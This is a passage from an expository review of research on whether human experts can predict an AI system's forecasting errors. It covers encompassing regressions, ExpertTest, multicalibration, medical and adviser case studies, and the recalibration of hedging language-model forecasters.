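Experiments in which experts predict the direction of an AI system's errors are hard to find, and there may be none from 2025 or 2026. The closest studies test whether people can predict where a system will succeed.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, they could be badly wrong. For example, people who saw a model answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B, which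 got the economics question right, got the arithmetic question wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then checked how well these expectations matched the real performance of eight models, all now very old. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model when at least 50% sure it would be right, but worst for a user who needed to be 99% sure, because its good answers had made people too confident. The gap at 99% was tiny, though, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and the best model at 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores also came from a small language model trained to imitate the survey answers, rather than directly from people.

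A more recent experiment measured expectations with money. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams and paid them 10 cents each time they correctly guessed whether it would succeed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

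People who had seen one error in ten examples bid 27 cents on average, and people who had seen five bid 21 cents. The error rate rose by 40 percentage points, but the bids fell by only 12% of the reward. Some caution about generalizing from ten examples is reasonable, and the bids also reflected how well people thought they could write instructions for the tool. Bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen errors on simple diagrams and people who had seen them on complicated ones. Testers could use similar bids to learn how likely people think a failure is, but they would still have to ask which direction people expect the errors to take.

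Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that experts can foresee where AI does badly. In *SciPredict*, they asked 15 language models and a group of human experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. Both groups also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment.

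| Experts' feasibility rating | Tasks | Experts' accuracy | Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (impossible) | 65 | 3% | 12% |
| 2 | 135 | 6% | 19% |
| 3 | 49 | 12% | 15% |
| 4 | 107 | 27% | 27% |
| 5 (very feasible) | 49 | 76% | 48% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was four times as accurate on the tasks that experts rated most feasible as on those they rated least feasible. Its own feasibility ratings predicted its accuracy less well. It was right on 21% of the tasks it rated 2, 28% of those it rated 4 and only 14% of those it rated 5.

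The models gave ratings instead of probabilities, so nobody can calculate their residuals. But if Claude Opus 4.5 had put its chance of being right at 23% on every task, which was its overall accuracy, that estimate would have been 25 points too low on the tasks experts rated 5 and 11 points too high on those they rated 1. Adjusting the 23% to match the model's accuracy at each expert rating would have lowered the Brier score from 0.177 to about 0.166. Adjusting it by the model's own ratings instead would have lowered the score by only about 0.003. Both gains are slightly overstated because the adjustments were chosen and tested on the same tasks.

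This is encouraging for anyone who wants experts to look for a model's errors, but the experts were judging whether a result was predictable, which affects people and models alike, rather than trying to predict the model's errors. The question format may also explain some of the pattern, since experts gave lower predictability ratings to questions with numerical answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worst on those. Newer models may be better at judging which results they can predict.

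On simpler tasks, human difficulty is a bad guide to where models fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. Human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types of task, so someone who expected the models to fail where people do would have ranked the types roughly backwards. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models struggled with counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

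The results probably differ from those of *SciPredict* because the tasks are hard for different reasons. An experiment's result can be unpredictable for everyone because the description leaves out something important, but people and models process pictures very differently. The selection of prompts may also have exaggerated the contrast, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that had made at least one model fail in a way that would look absurd to a person. They also measured human and model accuracy on overlapping but not identical sets of prompts. The people in the study only solved the tasks, so the study doesn't show how well they would have predicted the models' failures.

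Watching a model fail may not help experts much either. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the observation that small changes in wording can change whether a model succeeds, in ways that are hard to predict. Kelly and colleagues measured something similar by writing four versions of each task. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four versions right on four attempts each for 80.5% of the tasks. If its failures on different versions had been unrelated, the figure would have been 77.4%, so failing one version was only a weak sign that it would fail another.

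However, different models often failed on the same version. Where at least three models failed, the hardest of the four versions accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random version. Experts may therefore predict a system's failures better from other models' results on the same question than from the system's own results on similar questions.

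An expert might predict the direction of a few of the errors. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a detail that the testers had changed. Someone who knows the original puzzle could predict the specific wrong answer. Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses, such as an answer off by one. Hidden or overlapping objects repeatedly caused errors. An expert who suspects that models undercount overlapping objects could test this on new pictures by marking the model counts they think are too low before seeing the right answers.

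## Testing whether expert judgments carry information the system lacks

An analyst can use past cases to learn whether experts could have predicted a system's errors, even if the experts never saw its forecasts. Each case must include the system's forecast, the expert's own judgment and the outcome. Hospitals and banks often have thousands of such cases on file.

The analyst should first find out what information the experts and the system had each seen. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, language models had less to add to the other forecast when they had seen it. Paleka and colleagues warn that a system may have picked up human forecasts from public websites.

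### The encompassing regression

The regression described earlier, which estimates the best weight for the expert's forecast, also works as a test. With A for the system's forecast, H for the expert's and Y for the outcome, the analyst fits

Y − A = b(H − A) + error

and tests whether the slope *b* is zero. If it is, econometricians say that the system's forecast "encompasses" the expert's.

In the running example, the gap between the forecasts, H − A, is +0.3 or −0.3 and the slope is a third. The slope's standard error is roughly √(0.20 / (n × 0.09)), where 0.20 is the squared error left after the correction, 0.09 is the mean squared gap and *n* is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions the standard error is 0.047, so the slope is seven standard errors from zero, too far to be luck. With 50 questions the standard error is 0.21, and the same slope could easily be luck.

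The slope can be positive even if the expert knows nothing about individual cases. Suppose a system says 90% on half the questions and 10% on the rest, but the events happen 80% and 20% of the time. An expert who always says 50% will have a gap of −0.4 where the residual averages −0.1, and a gap of +0.4 where it averages +0.1. The slope is 0.25 only because the system is overconfident and the expert's forecasts are less extreme. To prevent this, the analyst can first recalibrate the system's forecasts using other cases, or add a constant and the system's forecast to the regression, so that the expert's unvarying 50% contributes nothing.

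The analyst also needs standard errors that don't assume constant variance and independent errors, as ordinary ones do. Yes-or-no outcomes vary more when the probability is near 50% than when it is near 0 or 100%, and errors on questions about the same event tend to be correlated. Tiwari and colleagues handled the correlation by treating questions about the same event as a cluster.

Some analysts prefer a probit regression, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) uses one to predict recessions from two models' forecasts. If the rival model's coefficient is zero, its forecast adds nothing to the other model's. The paper credits the idea behind this test, called encompassing, to a 1973 paper by Granger and Newbold. Anyone using this method should first convert each probability to the matching normal z-score. Otherwise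 even a perfect forecast won't quite fit the probit formula, and the rival's coefficient may differ from zero just because of that misfit.

A single slope can hide errors that cancel across topics, as in the earlier example of elections and the economy. Analysts can estimate a separate slope for each topic, but they should choose the topics before looking at the outcomes. When Tiwari and colleagues similarly gave each of nine forecast sources its own set of weights, instead of using one set for all, the Brier score fell by 0.0011, out of a total improvement of 0.0025.

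### ExpertTest

Old records often contain decisions instead of probabilities. A doctor who admits a patient may think the risk is 90%, or may think it is 10% and not want to take the chance. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test called ExpertTest that can use such records without a formula for how decisions relate to risk. To test a particular AI system, an analyst would do the following:

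1. Pair up cases to which the system gave the same forecast, using each case only once.
2. Calculate the experts' total loss on the paired cases, for example the sum of their squared errors.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two expert judgments, so that each case gets the judgment meant for the other. Calculate the loss again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say 1,000.
5. Count how often the shuffled judgments did at least as well as the real ones, settling ties at random. That share is, in effect, the p-value.

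If the experts know nothing beyond the forecast, swapping their judgments within a pair makes no difference, and the real loss should look like a typical shuffled one. If the real loss is lower than nearly all the shuffled ones, the experts could distinguish cases that the system did not.

Suppose two patients have the same risk score. A doctor puts the first patient's risk at 60% and the second's at 30%, and only the first falls ill. The doctor's squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. After a swap they add up to 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85. In general, swapping judgments h₁ and h₂ on cases with outcomes y₁ and y₂ raises the squared loss by

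2(y₁ − y₂)(h₁ − h₂).

The sign depends only on whether the doctor ranked the two patients correctly, so a doctor whose probabilities are all far too high can still do well on this test. The system's miscalibration can't produce a false result, because both patients in a pair have the same forecast. For the same reason, the test remains valid if the doctor saw the forecast, although a doctor who simply followed it would add no information.

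Trouble starts when the pairs don't match exactly. If one case has a forecast of 70% and the other 74%, an expert who thinks much like the system will tend to rate the second case higher, and will be right slightly more often than chance. Alur and colleagues show that, at the 5% significance level, the false-positive rate is at most

5% + [1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ] + 1/(K + 1),

where L is the number of pairs and K the number of shuffles. For each pair, one can ask how likely the two judgments were to fall the way they did instead of the other way round. The worst departure from an even chance is ε. It is zero for exact matches. If it is 0.001, the limit is about 15% with 100 pairs and 1,000 shuffles, but 68% with 1,000 pairs. These are worst cases, but they show why it is worth repeating the test on exact matches alone.

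### Emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and depends on nine characteristics, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome. They counted an outcome as adverse if the patient had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was readmitted within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had an adverse outcome.

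| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome whom the rule admitted | Other patients whom the rule sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

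Guidelines say patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home. A hospital that always followed this rule would have made the correct decision for 60% of patients, compared with 55% for the physicians, and would have sent home only slightly more of the patients who needed care. The physicians' low accuracy mostly reflects caution, since sending home a patient who is bleeding badly is a worse mistake than admitting one who is not.

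For ExpertTest, the researchers paired patients by the score's nine inputs rather than by the score itself. They started with the 100 closest pairs and increased the number to 1,808, the most that 3,617 patients allow.

| Pairs | Exact matches among them | Swaps that changed the loss | Swaps that raised it | Swaps that lowered it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
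| 250 | 250 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 500 | 23 | 21 | 2 | under 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 44 | 42 | 2 | under 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 1,543 | 70 | 66 | 4 | under 0.001 |

A swap changes the loss only if the physicians admitted just one of the two patients and just one had an adverse outcome. That happened in 70 of the 1,808 pairs. In 66 of them, the patient the physicians admitted was the one with the adverse outcome.

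The p-values go no lower than 0.001 because the researchers shuffled the data only 1,000 times, but for yes-or-no decisions we can calculate the probability directly. If the physicians knew nothing beyond the nine inputs, each swap that changed the loss would be equally likely to raise or lower it. Among the 1,000 closest pairs, all exact matches, 42 swaps raised the loss and 2 lowered it. Under that assumption, the chance of a split at least this favourable to the physicians would be about one in 18 billion.

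The result doesn't depend on how a hospital weighs sending home someone who needed care against admitting someone who didn't. When the physicians admitted the right patient, swapping the two decisions adds one mistake of each kind.

The outcome has a weakness, though. Only an admitted patient can have an urgent procedure in hospital, so admission may itself have led to some of the procedures that made the decision to admit look correct. Alur and colleagues think this effect is much reduced, because a specialist usually decides on the procedure, not the emergency physician, and because their data include patients who went home and returned. Those are good reasons, but they don't remove the effect entirely, and the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't account for decisions that change outcomes.

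### Private information or better reasoning

The physicians' extra information must have come from outside the nine inputs, because the paired patients were identical on all nine. Use of blood thinners is a likely example. They make severe bleeding more likely, and a physician can ask about them, but the score ignores them. The extra information could also be which hospital a patient was in. If one of the three hospitals had sicker patients and admitted more of them, knowing the hospital would help predict the outcome, even if no physician had noticed anything special.

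The conclusion is weaker if the analyst pairs cases by the system's forecast. Suppose two patients have a forecast of 30% but quite different charts, and a doctor correctly picks the one in greater danger. The analyst can't tell from the records whether the doctor learned something at the bedside or used the charts better than the system did. As with the radiologist in the earlier example, the two explanations require different remedies.

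Pairing by inputs as well as forecasts would settle the matter, but it is rarely possible with a modern system. A language model may read 40 pages of notes, for example, and no two patients have identical notes. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that ExpertTest doesn't scale well to inputs with many dimensions. An analyst can still pair by forecast plus one or two inputs that the system may be misusing, such as age. If the experts' advantage then disappears, they were probably making better use of those inputs, as long as enough pairs remain to detect an advantage. Asking experts for one forecast before they meet the patient and another afterwards, as described earlier, gives a clearer answer but requires new cases.

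The age of the score also limits what the hospital study shows about current AI. A system that reads the whole record may already account for the blood thinners, and physicians who can improve on a score with nine inputs may have nothing to add to a system with several thousand.

### Efficiency relative to a class of predictors

Matching patients on every input splits the data into small groups. In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the same patients by the nine inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Sorting by the score alone gives much larger groups, and the physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes at most scores. But a better formula using the same nine inputs might have left the physicians with nothing to add, so the finding applies only to this score.

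Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, work between these extremes. The analyst chooses a class of predictors, F, such as eight particular AI models or all decision trees up to a certain size, and looks for groups of cases that no predictor in the class can sort any further. A group S is α-indistinguishable if, for every predictor *f* in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α.

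Here X is the inputs, α is a small number, and the covariance measures how much the predictions and the outcomes rise and fall together within the group. A division of all cases into such groups is a multicalibrated partition. Multicalibration is stricter than ordinary calibration because it also requires that, among events with the same forecast, no predictor in the class can be used to identify which are more likely to happen.

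This is epistemic efficiency relative to a set of formulas instead of a set of people. If a system's forecast for each case is the average outcome in its group, the residuals average zero in every group, and no predictor in the class F has more than a negligible covariance with them. The system is therefore efficient, to within α, relative to anyone whose judgments amount to one of these predictors plus random mistakes. An expert who can predict the residuals must have information outside X or a way of reasoning outside F.

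The theory also gives a minimum for how much such an expert can help. Within a group, the squared error of any predictor *f* in the class is at least

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) − 2Cov(f, Y) + Var(f) ≥ Var(Y) − 2α.

A simple linear regression that instead predicts the outcome Y from the expert's judgment H has a squared error of Var(Y) − Cov(Y, H)²/Var(H). A judgment between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the regression's squared error is lower than that of every predictor in the class by at least 4Cov(Y, H)² − 2α. For example, if half the events in a group happen, and an expert's yes-or-no calls are right 60% of the time both for events that happen and for events that don't, the covariance is 0.05 and the regression's error is lower by at least 0.01 − 2α.

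How to interpret the expert's success depends on the class. If the class contains everything a computer could feasibly calculate from the inputs, the expert must have private information, because better reasoning can't explain the success. If it contains only eight particular models, a ninth model might do just as well as the expert.

In the follow-up on the emergency patients, Alur and colleagues used the class of decision trees that sort patients by at most three yes-or-no questions in a row. This reduced the 669 groups to seven. The physicians' decisions still carried some information within these groups, but added little on average. On 724 held-out patients, using the decisions lowered the mean squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that was not statistically significant. Alur and colleagues report a separate confidence interval for each error, but both errors come from the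 same patients, so an interval for the difference would be narrower and might give a clearer answer. The physicians clearly knew something that the nine inputs lacked, but nobody has shown that it would improve the forecasts much.

### Chest X-rays on which eight algorithms agree

Alur and colleagues also applied the method to detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, in 500 chest X-rays. They used eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition. Over all 500 X-rays, the algorithms and three radiologists were about equally accurate. But all eight algorithms predicted atelectasis for 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), so their predictions can't distinguish the X-rays in this group that show the condition from those that don't.

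The published rates imply that the condition was present in 106 of the 148 X-rays and absent in 42.

| | Correctly cleared, of 42 | Missed, of 106 | Correct answers, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues count this as a group on which the radiologists outperform every algorithm. They measure accuracy with a correlation, which is zero for any person or algorithm that gives the same answer every time. But a hospital that replaced the algorithms' answer with a radiologist's would have had one more correct answer at best and nine fewer at worst.

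The radiologists' answers are more useful as information than as replacements. When Radiologist 1 agreed with the algorithms, the condition was present in 79% of cases, and when Radiologist 1 disagreed, it was present in 49%. Forecasting 79% and 49% would give a Brier score of 0.187 on this group, against 0.203 for forecasting the group's average of 72% each time. (The gain is slightly overstated, because these percentages come from the same X-rays.)

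The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so private information about the patients can't explain this. They may have read the images better than the algorithms did. But the correct answer for each X-ray was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so the three may instead have shared habits with those five. A test that used a CT scan or the patient's later history as the outcome could distinguish between these explanations.

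In another experiment in the same paper, the humans clearly had more information than the algorithm. They looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithm received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human participants. But the humans' guesses still helped predict the outcome among photographs that had received similar forecasts from the algorithm.

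### Information that changes no decision

An expert can improve a forecast without changing what anyone does. Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose risk is above one in six, and the AI system estimates one patient's risk at 60%. A radiologist's opinion might move that estimate to 40% or 80%, but the hospital would treat the patient either way.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, criticise tests like ExpertTest for overlooking whether an expert's information would change a decision. They define the value of consulting an expert as the expected loss from sticking with the action that looked best before the expert spoke. If nothing the expert might say would change the best action, that value is zero, no matter how much the forecast improves.

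They measured this value for 25 combinations of five radiologists and five conditions on chest X-rays. When the hospital should act on any probability above one half, the radiologist's opinion had some estimated value in all 25. With the same radiologists and model, but a threshold of five-sixths, the opinion had estimated value in only seven, because the model rarely gave probabilities near that threshold. In the 10% of cases where the model and radiologist disagreed most, 97% of the opinions had no estimated value at the higher threshold, compared with 11% at one half.

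This doesn't make the model efficient, since its errors were predictable at either threshold. But it matters to a hospital that has to pay for the second opinion. A forecast may also inform several decisions with different thresholds, so information that doesn't help with one decision can still help with another.

### College advisers

Sometimes the records show only what experts did, and their actions were meant to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest to this problem. The researchers studied a programme at Georgia State University in which five advisers supported students with the help of an algorithm that flagged those at risk. The advisers logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave at each meeting, such as recommending a class schedule. After the researchers removed incomplete records, the data covered 424 students and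 3,507 meetings.

They paired students with similar characteristics, swapped the advisers' actions within pairs, and checked whether the real actions predicted high grades or re-enrolment better than the swapped ones did. They also ran every test in reverse, because advisers step in when they notice a student is struggling, so well-chosen help can accompany bad results.

Five kinds of help were significantly associated with an outcome. Developing a degree plan was associated with higher grades, and recommending a schedule with re-enrolment. The other three, which included advice about problems with progress towards a degree, were associated with lower grades. These five kinds made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions, and Schechtman and colleagues conclude that about two-thirds of the advisers' actions were potentially "expertly targeted".

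That figure needs caution, because a significant result for one kind of help doesn't mean that advisers chose well each time they gave it. All five p-values were between 0.039 and 0.050 after correction for multiple tests. The researchers also matched students mainly on what the university knew when they enrolled, such as their school grades, and left out their later college grades. An adviser who only read last term's transcript could therefore appear to have information that no algorithm had.

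Schechtman and colleagues count an action as expertly targeted only if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm didn't know, and it helps more because of that fact. For example, one adviser built a schedule with classrooms close together for a student who couldn't walk far. The researchers prove that records of students' characteristics, advisers' actions and later results can't establish all three conditions, however large the sample, because the same data can arise with or without such expertise. A student who asks for help with next term's schedule probably already plans to return, so their return may not be due to the help.

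The researchers therefore also read the advisers' notes and found many references to things like money troubles and personal circumstances. This makes it more plausible that the advisers had real expertise, but it doesn't show how much that expertise helped. An organisation that wants a clearer answer can ask its experts to write down a prediction before they act.

### The venture tournament

The studies described so far all found that experts had information to add, but *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, the venture tournament mentioned earlier, did not. Language models and people ranked 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise, while fundraising was still under way. The people were 346 managers, who each compared three pairs of projects, and three investors with MBA training, who each ranked all 30.

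The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking with a correlation of 0.74 to the true ranking. The best investor's correlation was 0.45. Combining the two rankings gave 0.67, and no pairing of a human with a model beat the best model alone.

These combinations gave both sides equal weight, but the published figures can be used to estimate roughly how better weights would have done. If an equal mixture of rankings with correlations of 0.74 and 0.45 reaches only 0.67, the two rankings must have a correlation of about 0.58 with each other. A noisier copy of the model's ranking that resembled it this closely would have a correlation of about 0.58 × 0.74 = 0.43 with the truth, barely below the investor's 0.45. Even the best weights would have left the combined correlation at about 0.74, the same as the model's alone, so the investor's ranking seems to have contained almost no information that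 the model's lacked.

With only 30 projects, however, that estimate is very uncertain. If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary ones, the data are compatible with an investor who could have raised the correlation from 0.74 to about 0.79. An investor would have had to raise it to about 0.81 for the tournament to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The tournament could therefore have missed a useful contribution. Even the evidence that the best model was more accurate than the best investor is inconclusive (p = 0.063). A second round with 26 projects gave similar results for the models but included no humans.

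Rank correlation may also fail to capture some of what people knew. The managers' combined ranking had a correlation of only 0.19 with the actual ranking, yet its top five projects raised 85% as much money as the five most successful projects. The best investor's top five raised 50%. Several models did about as well as the managers on this measure, so it doesn't show that the managers had anything to add. However, the tests of human and model combinations used only rank correlation.

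The design also removed the most likely source of a human advantage, which is information the model lacks. The investors and the models all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, written by another language model. The tournament is some evidence that these investors could not reason better than the best model from the same text. It did not test whether an investor who had met the founders or tried the prototype could do better.

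## Training residual models and deferral rules on the system's errors

An analyst with a system's past forecasts and their outcomes can also train a second model on the system's errors. This can be a residual model, which predicts the size and direction of each forecast's error, or a deferral rule, which selects cases to hand to a human. Either can refute a claim of efficiency if it improves accuracy on cases it was not trained on.

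### Recalibration

The simplest residual model uses only the forecast itself. With A for the system's forecast and Y for the outcome, the analyst fits

Y = a + bA + error

and tests whether the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) traces this kind of calibration to a 1969 paper by the economists Mincer and Zarnowitz. If either number is off, the residual averages a + (b − 1)A, so anyone who sees the forecast can predict part of its error.

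The earlier system forecasts 90% or 10% for events that happen 80% and 20% of the time, so its slope is 0.75 and its intercept is 0.125. A slope below 1 means that the system is overconfident. A system that forecast 60% and 40% for the same events would have a slope of 3, which means that its forecasts are too close to 50%. Its intercept would be −1 even though its forecasts are right on average, so the analyst should test the slope and intercept together.

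A straight line can push a corrected forecast below 0 or above 100%. Platt scaling avoids this by working with log-odds. It turns a forecast *p* into a corrected forecast *q*:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)).

For the hedging system, this version has an intercept of 0 and a slope of about 3.4. When the intercept is 0, a forecast of 50% does not change, and a slope above 1 moves every other forecast further from 50%.

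### The AIA Forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) reported in *AIA Forecaster* that the language models in Bridgewater AIA Labs' forecasting system hedged. In one example, OpenAI's o3 calculated a better than 99% chance that a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive any given week, then settled on 97% to allow for surprises. Some of that caution was sensible, because the question covered the month of the Paris Olympics. But the models hedged in general, and the researchers suspect that this comes from training on human feedback.

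The AIA Forecaster has ten agents search the news and forecast separately. A supervisor agent then looks up the points on which they disagree, and a final step multiplies the log-odds by √3, a value from earlier research. That moves a forecast of 60% to 67% and one of 85% to 95%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the uncorrected Brier score was 0.1140. The researchers compared several corrections:

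| Correction | Slope fixed in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression (any curve that keeps the forecasts in order) | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight-line regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Every correction helped, so the uncorrected system was not efficient relative to anyone who had a record of its forecasts and could do simple arithmetic. Platt scaling lost about half its benefit when the researchers fitted it on other questions, which suggests that how much the system hedges depends on the questions.

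Human crowds also hedge. The superforecasters' median forecasts on the same benchmark improved most with a slope of 1.72, almost exactly √3. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found slopes of 1.20 to 1.35 in the final prices of online prediction markets. Averaging is one likely reason. If ten people each have a different piece of evidence for an event and each says 70%, the combined evidence justifies more than 70%, but their average is still 70%. The AIA Forecaster also averages ten forecasts, so some of its hedging may come from averaging rather than from the models' training.

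### Whether newer models still hedge

The same laboratory later found that the correction from its earlier report made a newer model's forecasts worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) multiplied the log-odds of GPT-5.1's forecasts by √3, which worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A smaller multiplier might have helped, so GPT-5.1's forecasts may still be slightly too close to 50%.

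Elsewhere, the direction of the bias depends on the task. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found frontier models underconfident when they judged scientific evidence. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found a model overconfident when it estimated its chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates for 87 problems averaged 62%, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas forecasting 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.093.

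The evidence from football is mixed. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that, for each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the favourites it picked won more often than it predicted. But favourites in that tournament also won more often than the bookmakers' odds implied, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster might have looked underconfident too. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which averaged the forecasts of seven models, found no consistent bias.

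Some systems have an intercept error instead, meaning their forecasts are too high or too low on average. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), language models estimated the chance that late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Their average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%, but 75% of the trials were completed. DeepSeek's forecasts were also exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always forecasting the base rate, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.148.

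A forecast near the base rate can be appropriately cautious. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave four Claude models only the text of Polymarket questions, with no search. The models gave similar, cautious forecasts and scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for the base rate. With so little information, their caution may have been correct. Evaluators can use the slope, but not the spread of the forecasts, to distinguish justified caution from excessive hedging.

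*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that the same model was overconfident on a benchmark's Polymarket questions and underconfident on its questions from DBnomics, a source of statistical series. The paper corrects for this by fitting a shared slope and intercept, then giving each source its own adjustment. It penalizes large adjustments so that a source with few questions stays close to the others.

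These corrections need no experts and should come before any test of people. Metaculus found that recalibrating the forecasts of bots in its tournaments lowered their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

### Models that use the details of each case

A richer residual model also uses features of the case. For a hospital's risk score, these might include the patient's age, the ward, the nurse's notes and any reasoning the system wrote down. The analyst trains the model to predict Y − A from these features and the forecast, then adds the model's prediction to the forecast.

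Such a model can easily find patterns in noise. A linear regression with 50 useless features, fitted to 500 cases, will explain about 10% of the variation in the residuals by chance. On new cases, its corrections will increase the squared error by about 10%.

The test therefore needs later cases that were not used to develop the model. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on questions that had resolved before 1 March 2026. They chose among versions of it using questions released from 1 March to 26 April that had resolved before 10 May, and tested the chosen version on questions released from 10 May to 5 July. Splitting the questions only by release date could have leaked information about the test period into training, because a question released in January may resolve in June.

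All forecasts about the same event also need to be on the same side of the split. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* warns that its calibration results may be too optimistic because forecasts made on other dates about the same question stayed in the training data. The AIA Forecaster report has a similar weakness. It tested a combination of the system's forecasts and market prices on 1,610 questions, leaving out one question at a time, but these were 322 markets sampled on five dates each. The combination scored 0.106, against 0.126 for the system and 0.111 for the market. The overlap probably did little harm because the combination had only one weight to estimate, but a model that read the text of the questions could have memorised the answers.

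On the held-out cases, the analyst can measure the share of residual variation that the model explains:

share explained = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σr²,

where *r* is the residual and *r̂* the model's prediction of it. The formula compares the model with a prediction of zero, because zero is what efficiency implies. Since r − r̂ is also the error of the corrected forecast, the share explained equals the percentage fall in the Brier score, and a negative share means that the correction did harm. In the running example of 1,000 forecasts at 70%, the experts' sorting explains 0.01/0.21, or 4.8%. Small shares are normal even when the errors are clearly predictable, because most of the variation in yes-or-no outcomes is chance.

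Yuan and colleagues' method is a residual model in this sense, although their main aim was to stop related forecasts from contradicting one another. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by a larger margin. GPT-5.1 then searched for news and forecast all the questions. A much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and gave a new probability. The researchers had trained this model on past outcomes, with penalties for contradictions and for straying far from the original forecasts.

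| Method | Change in GPT-5.1's Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model with related questions and reasoning | −9.3% |
| Trained model, ten runs of the same question in place of related ones | −8.9% |
| Plain average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% |
| GPT-5.1 itself, given the related questions and reasoning | −5.8% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% |

The reasoning clearly helped the trained model, which gained much less from the forecasts alone. But much of the 9.3% improvement may come from reducing random variation between GPT-5.1's runs, which averaging ten runs also does. Compared with that average, the trained model lowered the Brier score by about 3%, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). An organisation that already averages several runs may therefore gain little from this method.

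### Whether a model's success counts as people predicting the error

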